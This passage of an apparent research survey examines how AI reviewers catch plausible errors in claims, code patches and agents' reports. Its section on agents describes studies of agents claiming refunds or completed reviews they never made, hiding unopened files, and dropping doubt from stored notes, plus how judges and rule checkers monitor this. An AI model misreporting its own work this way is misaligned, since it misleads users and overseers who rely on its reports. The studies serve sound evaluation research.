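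Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested whether the probabilities that three small models assign to text could reveal false claims. For each claim, they calculated how surprising it was to the model (the average negative logarithm of the probability of each token, which is a word or piece of a word) and subtracted the same figure for the model's own preferred answer. They set the threshold at a gap of 6, which means that the claim is on average about 400 times less probable per token than the model's answer. In the main test, this threshold would have held back 77% of the lies about known facts, but also 75% of the legitimate updates, because the gap measures whether a claim contradicts the model's knowledge, and a true update can do that as much as a lie.

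Newer models may be more likely to accept a source that contradicts their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to judge only whether an answer matched a supplied reference, and then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Across the models, the drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the model's own beliefs. This suggests that the older models understood the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

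Claims about recent events raise a similar difficulty. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024, but only 49% of those from after its training. However, a model can reject some false claims about recent events without recent knowledge. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged 800 invented claims about eight events from after its training cutoff and gave its basis for each verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of its verdicts on the Paris Olympics and three other events, but for only 17% of those on the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum are old, and a model needs no news from 2024 to reject the idea that the forum implants microchips. These figures depend on the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong.

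A reviewer can also decline to judge. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the 61,514 claims and judged 73% of the rest correctly, or only about 42% of all the claims. An author may still prefer no verdict to a confident wrong one.

### The same claims with a web search

Search can replace missing knowledge if the reviewer uses it and the answer is online. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without search on about 6,100 political claims. The models had to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

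Without search, the standard models had macro F1 scores (averages over the six verdicts) of only about 0.1 to 0.3. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. The search versions are separate models, so search may not account for the whole difference. The researchers could test Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with search on and off, and it did worse with search on. It included a web link in only 14 of its answers, which suggests that it rarely made good use of search.

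The gain for the GPT models is also a generous estimate of how much search can help a reviewer, because PolitiFact's own articles were online. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers. Professional fact-checkers will rarely have published verdicts on the claims in a new business report.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to as much as 0.90. They conclude that such models reason well enough about the right information and are limited mainly by their access to it. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the label.

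## Plausible but wrong code

A failed project test reveals an error in the code, much as a table reveals an error in a relapse rate that contradicts it. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a change can pass them all and still break a requirement. Such a change resembles a plausible falsehood, because it looks right and none of the checks supplied with it show the error.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this sort in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. To delete an index from a database table, Django searched for an index on the relevant columns and expected exactly one match. If the table also had a rule that values in those columns must be unique, the search returned two matches and Django crashed.

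Unlike a reviewer of text, a reviewer of code can generate outside evidence on the spot by running the code. Checking the approval year in the trial report requires a record from somewhere else, which may be unavailable. But if a reviewer doubts Django's search, it can create a table with both an index and a uniqueness rule, delete the index and see what happens. It still has to think of trying that kind of table, and it has to know what the code was supposed to do, which a test run alone can't show.

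*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with planted bugs, which tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that a model critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. The models also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. Most of the code was short, so the results may not carry over to changes in a large project.

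### Ninety patches that passed their tests

Shen and colleagues studied errors that AI agents had made themselves, rather than planted errors. They took 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to resolve a real problem report, or "issue", from an open-source project. All 90 were for Django and passed the benchmark's tests. A later project, SWE-ABS, derived stricter tests from the official fixes. The 60 patches that failed these tests counted as wrong, and the 30 that passed counted as correct.

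After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked every label against seven written rules and changed eleven. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, nearly all because the failing test required a detail the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function. Three went from correct to wrong because the official fix handles some input that the patch does not. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Relabelling after seeing the verdicts can bias a study in the reviewer's favour, but the researchers checked all the labels, not just the disputed ones. The original labels also lead to the same decisions on their hypotheses.

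Three Claude 5.5 models, Opus and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, reviewed each patch once at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting influences how much a model thinks, writes and uses its tools before it answers. Each reviewer received the issue and the repository with the patch applied, and it could run programs and write its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests, the official fix or anything the agent had written about its patch. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

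| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
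| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part. They chose the hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after collecting the data, so those results are exploratory.

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, while false alarms were much rarer. Some of the low false-alarm rates may reflect a lack of checking, since a reviewer that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any thinking, 12 of them correct and six wrong, and every review without thinking ended in acceptance.

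Suppose that 1,000 patches arrive and 16.7% of them are wrong, which is the share of passing Django patches that the stricter tests reject across all the agents on record. Opus at medium effort would accept 26/55 of the 167 wrong patches, about 79, and 33/35 of the 833 correct ones, about 785. Of the 864 accepted patches, 9.1% would be wrong, so the review would nearly halve the share of wrong patches. But it would also reject 48 correct patches along with 88 wrong ones. About a third of its rejections would therefore be mistaken, even though it rejects only 6% of correct patches. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, a third of the accepted ones would be wrong too.

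### Patches accepted despite a stated concern

The reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times across the nine settings. They raised a specific functional concern in 163 of these reviews, only hedged in 21, and raised no concern in 106. Shen and colleagues also had the comments compared with each patch's known defect, and found that 111 of the 290 reviews named the defect and 64 more named it in part. Haiku at high effort, for example, accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

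Many wrong acceptances therefore came from how the reviewer judged a problem it had already found. Of the 495 reviews of wrong patches, 146 (29%) named the defect and rejected the patch, and another 111 named the defect but accepted the patch. A developer who reads the comments as well as the verdict would find the defect described in 52% of the reviews. Fang and colleagues saw something similar with papers, where their reviewer sometimes logged an error but left it out of the review.

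Of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 named the defect that the stricter test checks, 23 named it in part, and 36 named something else. Some of those 36 may have given a valid reason that no test covers. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, which count as false alarms, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares.

Of the 232 reviews that rejected code, including false alarms, 216 gave either a concrete input and its output or a command the reviewer had run and its result. A developer can check such an objection by rerunning the example, which is seldom possible when a reviewer objects to a sentence in a report.

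Claude models did all of this comment coding, and no person checked it. Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Shen develops Trust My Bot, the agent system whose review step prompted the study, and another author belongs to the same project. The main result does little to promote such a step, since the paper concludes that no setting is a strong safeguard, but relying on Claude to judge Claude is a real weakness.

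### Did the issue require what the test checks?

A reviewer that notices a limitation and still accepts the patch may be right, because the stricter tests come from the official fix, which is only one way to resolve the issue and may do more than the issue asks for. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32, and unclear for 14. The other three were the patches relabelled as wrong, which fail no test.

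If the 32 patches are acceptable, much of the apparent failure disappears, because a reviewer told to reject only for unmet requirements would be right to accept them, with or without a comment. The researchers had two hypotheses about accuracy: that models accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, and that medium effort is at most 15 percentage points worse than high effort. With the 32 patches excluded, the data no longer support either hypothesis for any model.

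For the first hypothesis, the objection makes the benefit of effort less certain, but this seems to be due more to the smaller sample than to any change in the effect. With all 55 patches, Opus's acceptance rate for wrong patches was 22 percentage points lower at high effort than at low effort. With the remaining 23, the difference is still 22 points, from 57% down to 35%, but the 95% interval now runs from 44 points lower to 1 point higher. The difference for Haiku shrinks only from 27 to 26 points.

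It undermines the overall acceptance rates more. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the six patches where the issue clearly requires the tested behaviour. The Wilson interval for one in six runs from 3% to 56%, so Opus could be a good reviewer or a poor one. The classification of the patches is also uncertain, because a single model made it after the results were known. Until people who know Django have checked the 32 patches, the 45% is best read as the rate at which Opus disagreed with a strict answer key.

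### When the reviewer remembers the official fix

In the citation tests, reviewers seemed to do better when they knew the literature. Shen and colleagues found the opposite association for code. They gave Opus only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every changed line that wasn't already in the issue, which suggests it had seen the fix in training. When reviewing at medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 27% for those it partly recalled.

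One possible explanation is that Opus compares a patch with the fix it remembers and accepts anything that looks similar, without testing the difference. Another is that the patches for well-remembered issues are harder to review. The grouping is also rough, since 9 of the 67 issues changed groups when the researchers repeated the recall test, which they ran only for Opus.

### Bugs that people found

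A benchmark can avoid part of the dispute over requirements by using bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) introduces one called CRBugBench, with 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project merged the change into its code, and in the rest, someone discovered it only afterwards. For the bugs discovered later, the researchers traced the fix back to the change that had last edited the faulty lines, and used a model to remove cases in which that change had not caused the bug. They checked 40 bugs from both halves by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable.

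The reviewer returns a list of comments on a code change, most serious first, without being told that the change contains a bug. A panel of three models then decides whether any of the comments identifies the bug. Within its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they caught after it. All ten models did worse on the bugs caught after the merge, by 15 to 23 percentage points.

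The later bugs are the better match for plausible falsehoods, because the original review missed them. The gap suggests that code that misleads human reviewers also tends to mislead models, but it doesn't prove this, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. If they sometimes blamed the wrong change for a later bug, that would lower only the rate for the later bugs.

They also found that, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the severity of the bug, the odds of detection were 2.6 times higher for bugs visible in the changed lines than for bugs that require other files, knowledge of the project or a test run to detect. At that ratio, a model that found half of the less visible bugs would find 72% of the visible ones. On 800 further tasks from two private company repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the private bugs were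 visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this accounted for about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because the models were less familiar with the private code, none of which was in their training data.

The rates of 79.6% and 64.2% aren't directly comparable to the much lower rates for Django patches, because CRBugBench gives credit for any comment that identifies the bug, whether or not the reviewer would have blocked the change. Under a similar rule, Opus 5.5 at high effort would have caught 36 of the 55 wrong Django patches, or 65%, because it named the defect in 22 rejections and 14 acceptances. CRBugBench also has no false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers didn't assess whether comments that didn't identify the known bug were correct.

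### Reading the code without running it

The reviewers in CRBugBench could run the code but seldom did. Yang and colleagues found that they used 75% of their turns to read and search, and only 8% to run code. Among the six strongest models, 95.6% of the runs opened the file with the bug, 80.2% commented on that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. So in many runs, the reviewer read the faulty file but misjudged it.

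A reviewer can check whether plausible code is wrong by running a test. In a task from GitExtensions, a desktop program for managing code, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools, built a small test and showed that a required file was missing from the finished package. Yang and colleagues give this as an example of a bug that other models missed.

An author's comments and descriptions can make faulty code more convincing. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description of the change both described behaviour that the code did not have, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. In another task, Claude Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. AI agents that wrongly report success create a similar problem, which the Django experiment excluded by withholding the agents' messages.

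Giving models more of the surrounding code does not always improve their reviews. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 proposed changes. The models found 15% to 31% of these problems when given the changed lines and a short summary, and all eight did worse with more context. The decline was concentrated in problems that depend on other code in the same file, where the extra context should have helped. Kumar attributes the decline to diluted attention in long prompts, but the longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the shortest, so how the context was selected or arranged may be a better explanation.

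### What more effort buys

Each model reviewed the same Django patches at every level of effort, so the comparison depends only on the patches where its verdict changed. Opus rejected 13 wrong patches at high effort that it had accepted at low effort, and the reverse happened once. If effort made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of at least 13 of the 14 favouring high effort would be (14 + 1)/2¹⁴, or about 0.0009. The split was 16 to 1 for Haiku and 12 to 3 for Sonnet. Sonnet's result has a probability of 0.018, slightly too high to meet the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used because they were testing several hypotheses at once.

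Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, at 41 cents per additional catch. High effort added only one more catch, at $2.30. Sonnet caught three more at medium effort and another six at high effort. Haiku caught eight more at medium effort and another seven at high effort. It also raised five more false alarms at medium effort, three of which disappeared at high effort. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches and Opus at medium effort rejected 29, but Haiku cost about 8% as much.

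The models checked more at higher effort. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34. Opus's median number of test runs rose from one at low effort to two at medium and high effort. Its gains followed the same pattern, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether the additional runs caused the better verdicts.

In CRBugBench, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at low effort and 57% at maximum effort, which cost 23 times as much. Prompting for a more comprehensive list of findings raised detection by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost about 10% more. It did almost nothing for Claude Opus 5, which already returned long lists.

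### How far the matching judge moves the score

Pereira and colleagues tested how much a detection rate depends on the model that scores the comments. Their test set has 174 changes that each introduced a defect developers later fixed. GPT-5.2 reviewed each change in one attempt, with the changed lines and the description but no tools. Three judges scored the same comments under three sets of instructions. Each judge decided whether a comment identified the known defect, made another valid point, or was noise. In the last column, the first two kinds of comment count as useful.

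| Judge | Instructions | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Balanced | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| | Strict | 25.9% | 38.2% |
| | Lenient | 27.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Balanced | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| | Strict | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| | Lenient | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Balanced | 29.3% | 77.8% |
| | Strict | 21.8% | 41.1% |
| | Lenient | 26.4% | 15.4% |

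The same reviews contain 38 catches according to one judge and 54 according to another. The usefulness scores vary far more, from 15.4% to 99.1%. All three judges gave higher usefulness scores under the "balanced" instructions than under the "lenient" ones, probably because the "balanced" version told them to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful.

Comparisons under a single judge are more reliable. Pereira and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 criticise and revise its own reviews, and the revised reviews caught more defects in all nine combinations of judge and instructions. But the lowest score for the revised reviews was 29.3%, below the 31.0% that the first attempts scored with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that revision made the reviews worse.

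Human judges would not remove the uncertainty. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into the same three categories, each pair agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments.

A reviewer can also score high on usefulness and still miss most defects. On average, the judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how helpful its comments seemed would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing so many.

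## False claims by AI agents about their own work

The reviewers in the Django experiment never saw what the agents had written about their patches. In ordinary use, an agent hands over its work with a statement that the task is done, that it read all the files, or that a figure came from a particular command. A reviewer that believes such statements has less reason to look for faults, such as errors in a patch that the tests missed.

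Suppose an agent writes the trial report and adds, "I opened all 14 cited papers and recalculated the relapse rate from the patient data." If it opened only three papers and copied the rate from an earlier draft, the statement is false but reads just like a true one. A reviewer can't detect this from general knowledge, because the claim is about what one program did in one session. The trial report may not reveal it either, since the copied rate could be correct. The evidence is in the record of the agent's actions (the files it opened, the commands it ran and the output it received) or in the state of the system it was supposed to change.

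### Failed tasks reported as finished

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and looks for it in 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark checks whether the system ends in the correct state, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 runs. In their closing messages, they claimed success in 616 of these (36%), admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 753, and were unclear in the rest.

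Five models then judged about 300 of the runs. Each output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence in that verdict. Advani combined the two into a suspicion score. "Completed" with 90% confidence gives 0.1, and "not completed" with 90% confidence gives 0.9.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. Suppose three false successes get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two real successes get 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each false success with each real one gives six pairs, and the false success scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a judge that scores every false success above every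 real one gets 1.

| Judge | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | Only user requests and tool output | With the full task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not run |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |

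No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. Neither a checklist nor an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn helped. All five models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

Giving the judges the task specification may have helped them a little or not at all. Compared with the prompt that shows the whole conversation, the specification raised Sonnet's score by 0.056 and GPT-4o's by 0.041, but with about 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04. Advani argues that the judges had the information and failed to use it, because Sonnet's score with the specification (0.632) was no better than its best score without it (0.640). But the 0.640 comes from a prompt that removes the closing message.

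The judges' scores also varied with the agents' wording. Messages that admitted failure received suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than messages that claimed success. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But the judges gave similar credit to true and false claims of success.

Some of the false successes may not contain a false statement, because Advani's labels depend on the benchmark's verdict and the wording of the closing message. If an agent made the refund it reported but forgot the customer's second request, the run could still count as a false success, and a judge would have to notice the omission to catch it. The labels are reasonably consistent, since a human check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of them.

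In a second test, on a benchmark of everyday apps, AppWorld, the best AUROC was 0.54, but this low score is weak evidence that the judges missed false claims. The test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges again had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always "no", so a judge that gave that answer every time with equal confidence would score 0.5.

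A simple classifier that learns which words and phrases are associated with false successes scored about 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks. Advani reports that it found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were much more common in its runs. The share of false successes found equals the share of runs flagged, times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of runs that are false successes. By this formula, false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have found only 22% of the false successes.

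The AUROC scores don't depend on this mix, so the classifier was still clearly better. But it has only learned how false success tends to sound in one kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on the shop's, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

An AI reviewer can also misreport its own review. In the batch experiment by Parekh and colleagues, a text search was enough to expose the invented audit findings, but searching the reviewed documents cannot show whether the reviewer read them.

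Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left files unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). According to a model that compared each final report with this count, 409 of the 774 reports claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap, and 152 admitted it.

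The researchers had also planted defects in the files.

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened, didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Reviewers that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. Reviewers that admitted incomplete coverage missed even more, partly because these admissions were most common in the proof task, where defects were harder to find. A false claim leaves users unaware that they should check what the reviewer skipped, but it doesn't cause the misses.

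Agents completed more reviews when they were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents. But when a review remained incomplete, agents still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to every review.

### Hearsay stored as fact

Agents often condense a conversation into notes that they or other agents use later. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores that Alice became an administrator on a certain date. The note reads better than the original because it leaves out the words that signalled doubt. A later step uses the note to give Alice access she never had.

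Kwon showed models such notes along with their sources and asked whether the notes would mislead a later reader. One set contained 44 notes that a model had written in ordinary operation, 20 of them misleading. The other contained 46 invented cases, 26 of them misleading, in which the source often contained phrases of doubt like "rumor has it". Kwon also tested a rule-based checker, which uses word lists to check whether expressions of doubt, sources, negations and conditions are kept in the note.

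| Checker | Misleading notes found, real output | Misleading notes found, invented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 20 | 24 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 20 | not run |
| Rule-based checker | 19 of 20 | 15 of 26 |

Haiku missed 14 of the 20 misleading notes from real output. It often explained that the note preserved the core fact, so it was apparently checking whether the note kept the source's claim and overlooking that the note had dropped the source's doubt about it. When the source made its doubt very obvious, Haiku caught nearly everything. Because Haiku had both the note and the source each time, this is some of the better evidence that plausibility matters by itself. However, the two sets of notes also differ in other ways, and asking Haiku a different question might have produced different answers.

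Kwon tuned the rule-based checker's thresholds on the same collection of real notes used to test it, which gave it an advantage on those notes. Kwon also wrote the invented cases to avoid the checker's word lists, which put it at a disadvantage there. About a quarter of its flags on the real notes were wrong, while Haiku made no wrong flags. Kwon was the only person who labelled the notes. When 40 notes from another collection were labelled a second time, the second label matched the first in only 28 cases.

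In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar loss in longer work. Eight models wrote reports for simulated parliamentary committees from witnesses' written evidence. In each inquiry, two witnesses each attached two limitations to their main claim, such as a small sample or a restricted time period. When the reports cited these claims, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the prompt listed the duties of a committee chair. The exact rate is uncertain because three human annotators who labelled a sample put the loss between 14% and 85%.

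### Fixed rules and model judgment

A rule can compare a date, a file name or a command regardless of how convincing a report sounds. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests this on agents that reconfigure computer networks. Before the system accepts a job as complete, it collects command outputs and records which router produced each one and when.

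The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound dossiers. One contained an outdated snapshot, one credited an output to a command outside the agreed list, one included an observation that a later observation contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time, including those with internal contradictions. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

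The perfect score shows only that a program can detect these four defects once someone has thought of them, because the researchers had written the rules for exactly those defects. The models' score is more informative, though it comes from only six situations and two small models. Repeating each assessment added little, since the models made the same mistake each time.

Rules do worse when what they check for can take many forms. English has relatively few ways to say "not", and Kwon's list of negations found 94% of the marked cases in text it wasn't built for. Expressions of doubt are harder to list. After Kwon added forty expressions to the lists, the checker's detection rate rose from 25% to 92% on the test those expressions came from, but it was only 14% on a new set. Rules also miss problems they weren't written to catch. In a collection of business emails, 27 of the 29 misleading notes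 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims, which Kwon's main checks don't cover.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which combining the two methods gave a modest improvement. Six agents wrote summaries, drafts and status entries from synthetic patient records. Many of the records included an outside document with a misleading statement. In one case, an agent correctly recorded that nobody had communicated a new pulmonary embolism, but it also added a finding from another examination and marked that finding as communicated. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to the other examination.

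Without these safeguards, 19.4% of the runs contained at least one serious error, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body. Eleven rules lowered this to 16.7%, a reduction that could be due to chance. Adding a model that compared each entry with the sources lowered it further to 13.2%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, about two-thirds of the blocked entries would have caused no error.

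### When the tool output leaves something out

A record of actions can mislead. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. An agent that then tells the user there are 20 documents is wrong, but its answer agrees with everything it saw, so a reviewer with the same output can't detect the error.

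Jeffries built 40 cases around four kinds of omission and wrote one false answer for each. Three models judged whether the tool output supported the answer, once with the original output and once with a version that stated what the original had left out.

| What the original output omitted | False answers accepted, original | False answers accepted, complete |
|---|---|---|
| That the search covered only part of a text | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
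| That the list of results was cut short | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three kinds, the models went from accepting all 90 wrong answers to rejecting all 90. The new wording made plausible false answers contradict the output directly. For example, one false answer was that the archive had exactly 20 documents, but the new output described these as the first 20 of 4,772. Some of the new wording also included warnings about what not to conclude. Jeffries included no correct answers in this test, so a model that rejected everything after seeing a warning would have done just as well.

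For the identifiers, the complete output labelled a number as a document number, but the false answer presented it as the number of a scanned page. The models accepted almost half of these answers even though the output contained the evidence against them.

In another test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, and varied both the evidence and the question. When the models saw only the original output, they accepted 96% of the answers when asked whether they were supported and 98% when asked whether they were correct. With the missing facts added, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. Reviewers may therefore need to be given the missing facts and asked whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it is supported.

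### Missing evidence or poor judgment?

Jeffries' 90 reversals suggest that reviewers judge well once they have the evidence. Advani's results suggest the opposite, but the two studies gave reviewers very different evidence. Jeffries added a sentence that directly refuted the answer. Advani's judges received a long conversation, and in some tests a specification of what the agent should have done, but not the final state of the database. They had to work out from the agent's actions whether the result was right. Advani's study is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than its conclusion implies.

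Some reviewers failed even though they had the evidence. The models Kwon tested had the source next to the note, the two small models had the defective dossiers, and the models Jeffries tested had the labelled identifiers. In all three tests, the reviewer had to notice that a seemingly minor detail (a missing "someone said", a date, a label) changed what the text established, which is harder than seeing a direct conflict between two numbers.

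Smyth and colleagues found that their agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in the agents' tool output, and 1.8% when they hadn't. But the researchers had kept only defects that a model could identify when given just the relevant files, so the test provides little evidence about errors that are hard to judge.

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how it receives the evidence. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier they built for agents that operate websites. It turns the task into criteria, then picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run for each one. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it wrongly accepted 8% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 31% of the successful ones. An older verifier, which used the same model (GPT-5.2) but selected screenshots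 only once for the whole task, wrongly accepted 26% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 29% of the successful ones. The new verifier also had written criteria and the agent's final answer, so the screenshot selection may not explain all of the improvement.

For a verifier that only passes or fails a run, the AUROC is the average of the share of failed runs it rejects and the share of successful runs it accepts. Here those shares are 92% and 69%, so the AUROC is about 0.80, well above that of Advani's judges. The tasks differ, and some of the failed runs may have been openly unsuccessful, which would make them easier to reject. Even so, Advani's 0.65 is not a general limit on how well models can judge.

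Missing evidence seems to be the first obstacle, because even a judge with good judgment can't recover a fact that the input doesn't contain. Judgment becomes the obstacle when the evidence is present but only implies the error. An experimenter could test this by adding a line with the final database entry to Advani's conversations. If the judges then caught nearly every false success, missing evidence would have been their main problem.

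### Avoiding an error without reporting it

A reviewer can have the evidence, judge it correctly and still not report the error. Xie and colleagues also had their eight models act as judges in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. They planted a false procedural fact, most often about how the lower court had ruled, in one side's argument and left the correct record in the case files.

The models repeated the falsehood as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). The true figure may be lower, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 such cases in a sample. But with an ordinary prompt, 9% of the rulings pointed out the error. The others mostly gave the correct fact without comment or didn't mention the matter. When the prompt listed a judge's duties, including checking arguments against the record, the share that pointed out the error rose to 25%.

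The models had to write a ruling, not a list of faults, so these figures don't measure how well the models would review. Some may also have avoided the error because they remembered the case. Still, Xie and colleagues found that about 97% of the rulings avoided the falsehood, while the detection rate was only 9%. Someone who reads only a ruling that leaves out the error wouldn't learn that one side had misstated the record, and would have no reason to check that side's other claims. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, pointing out the error in 53% of its rulings with the ordinary prompt and 84% with the list of duties.

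## Reading procedure, pooled reviewers and false alarms

A reviewer can catch more errors without new evidence by reading the work in smaller pieces or by pooling its comments with those of other reviewers. Both methods produce longer lists of comments, and someone has to work out which are right.

### Reading a paper passage by passage

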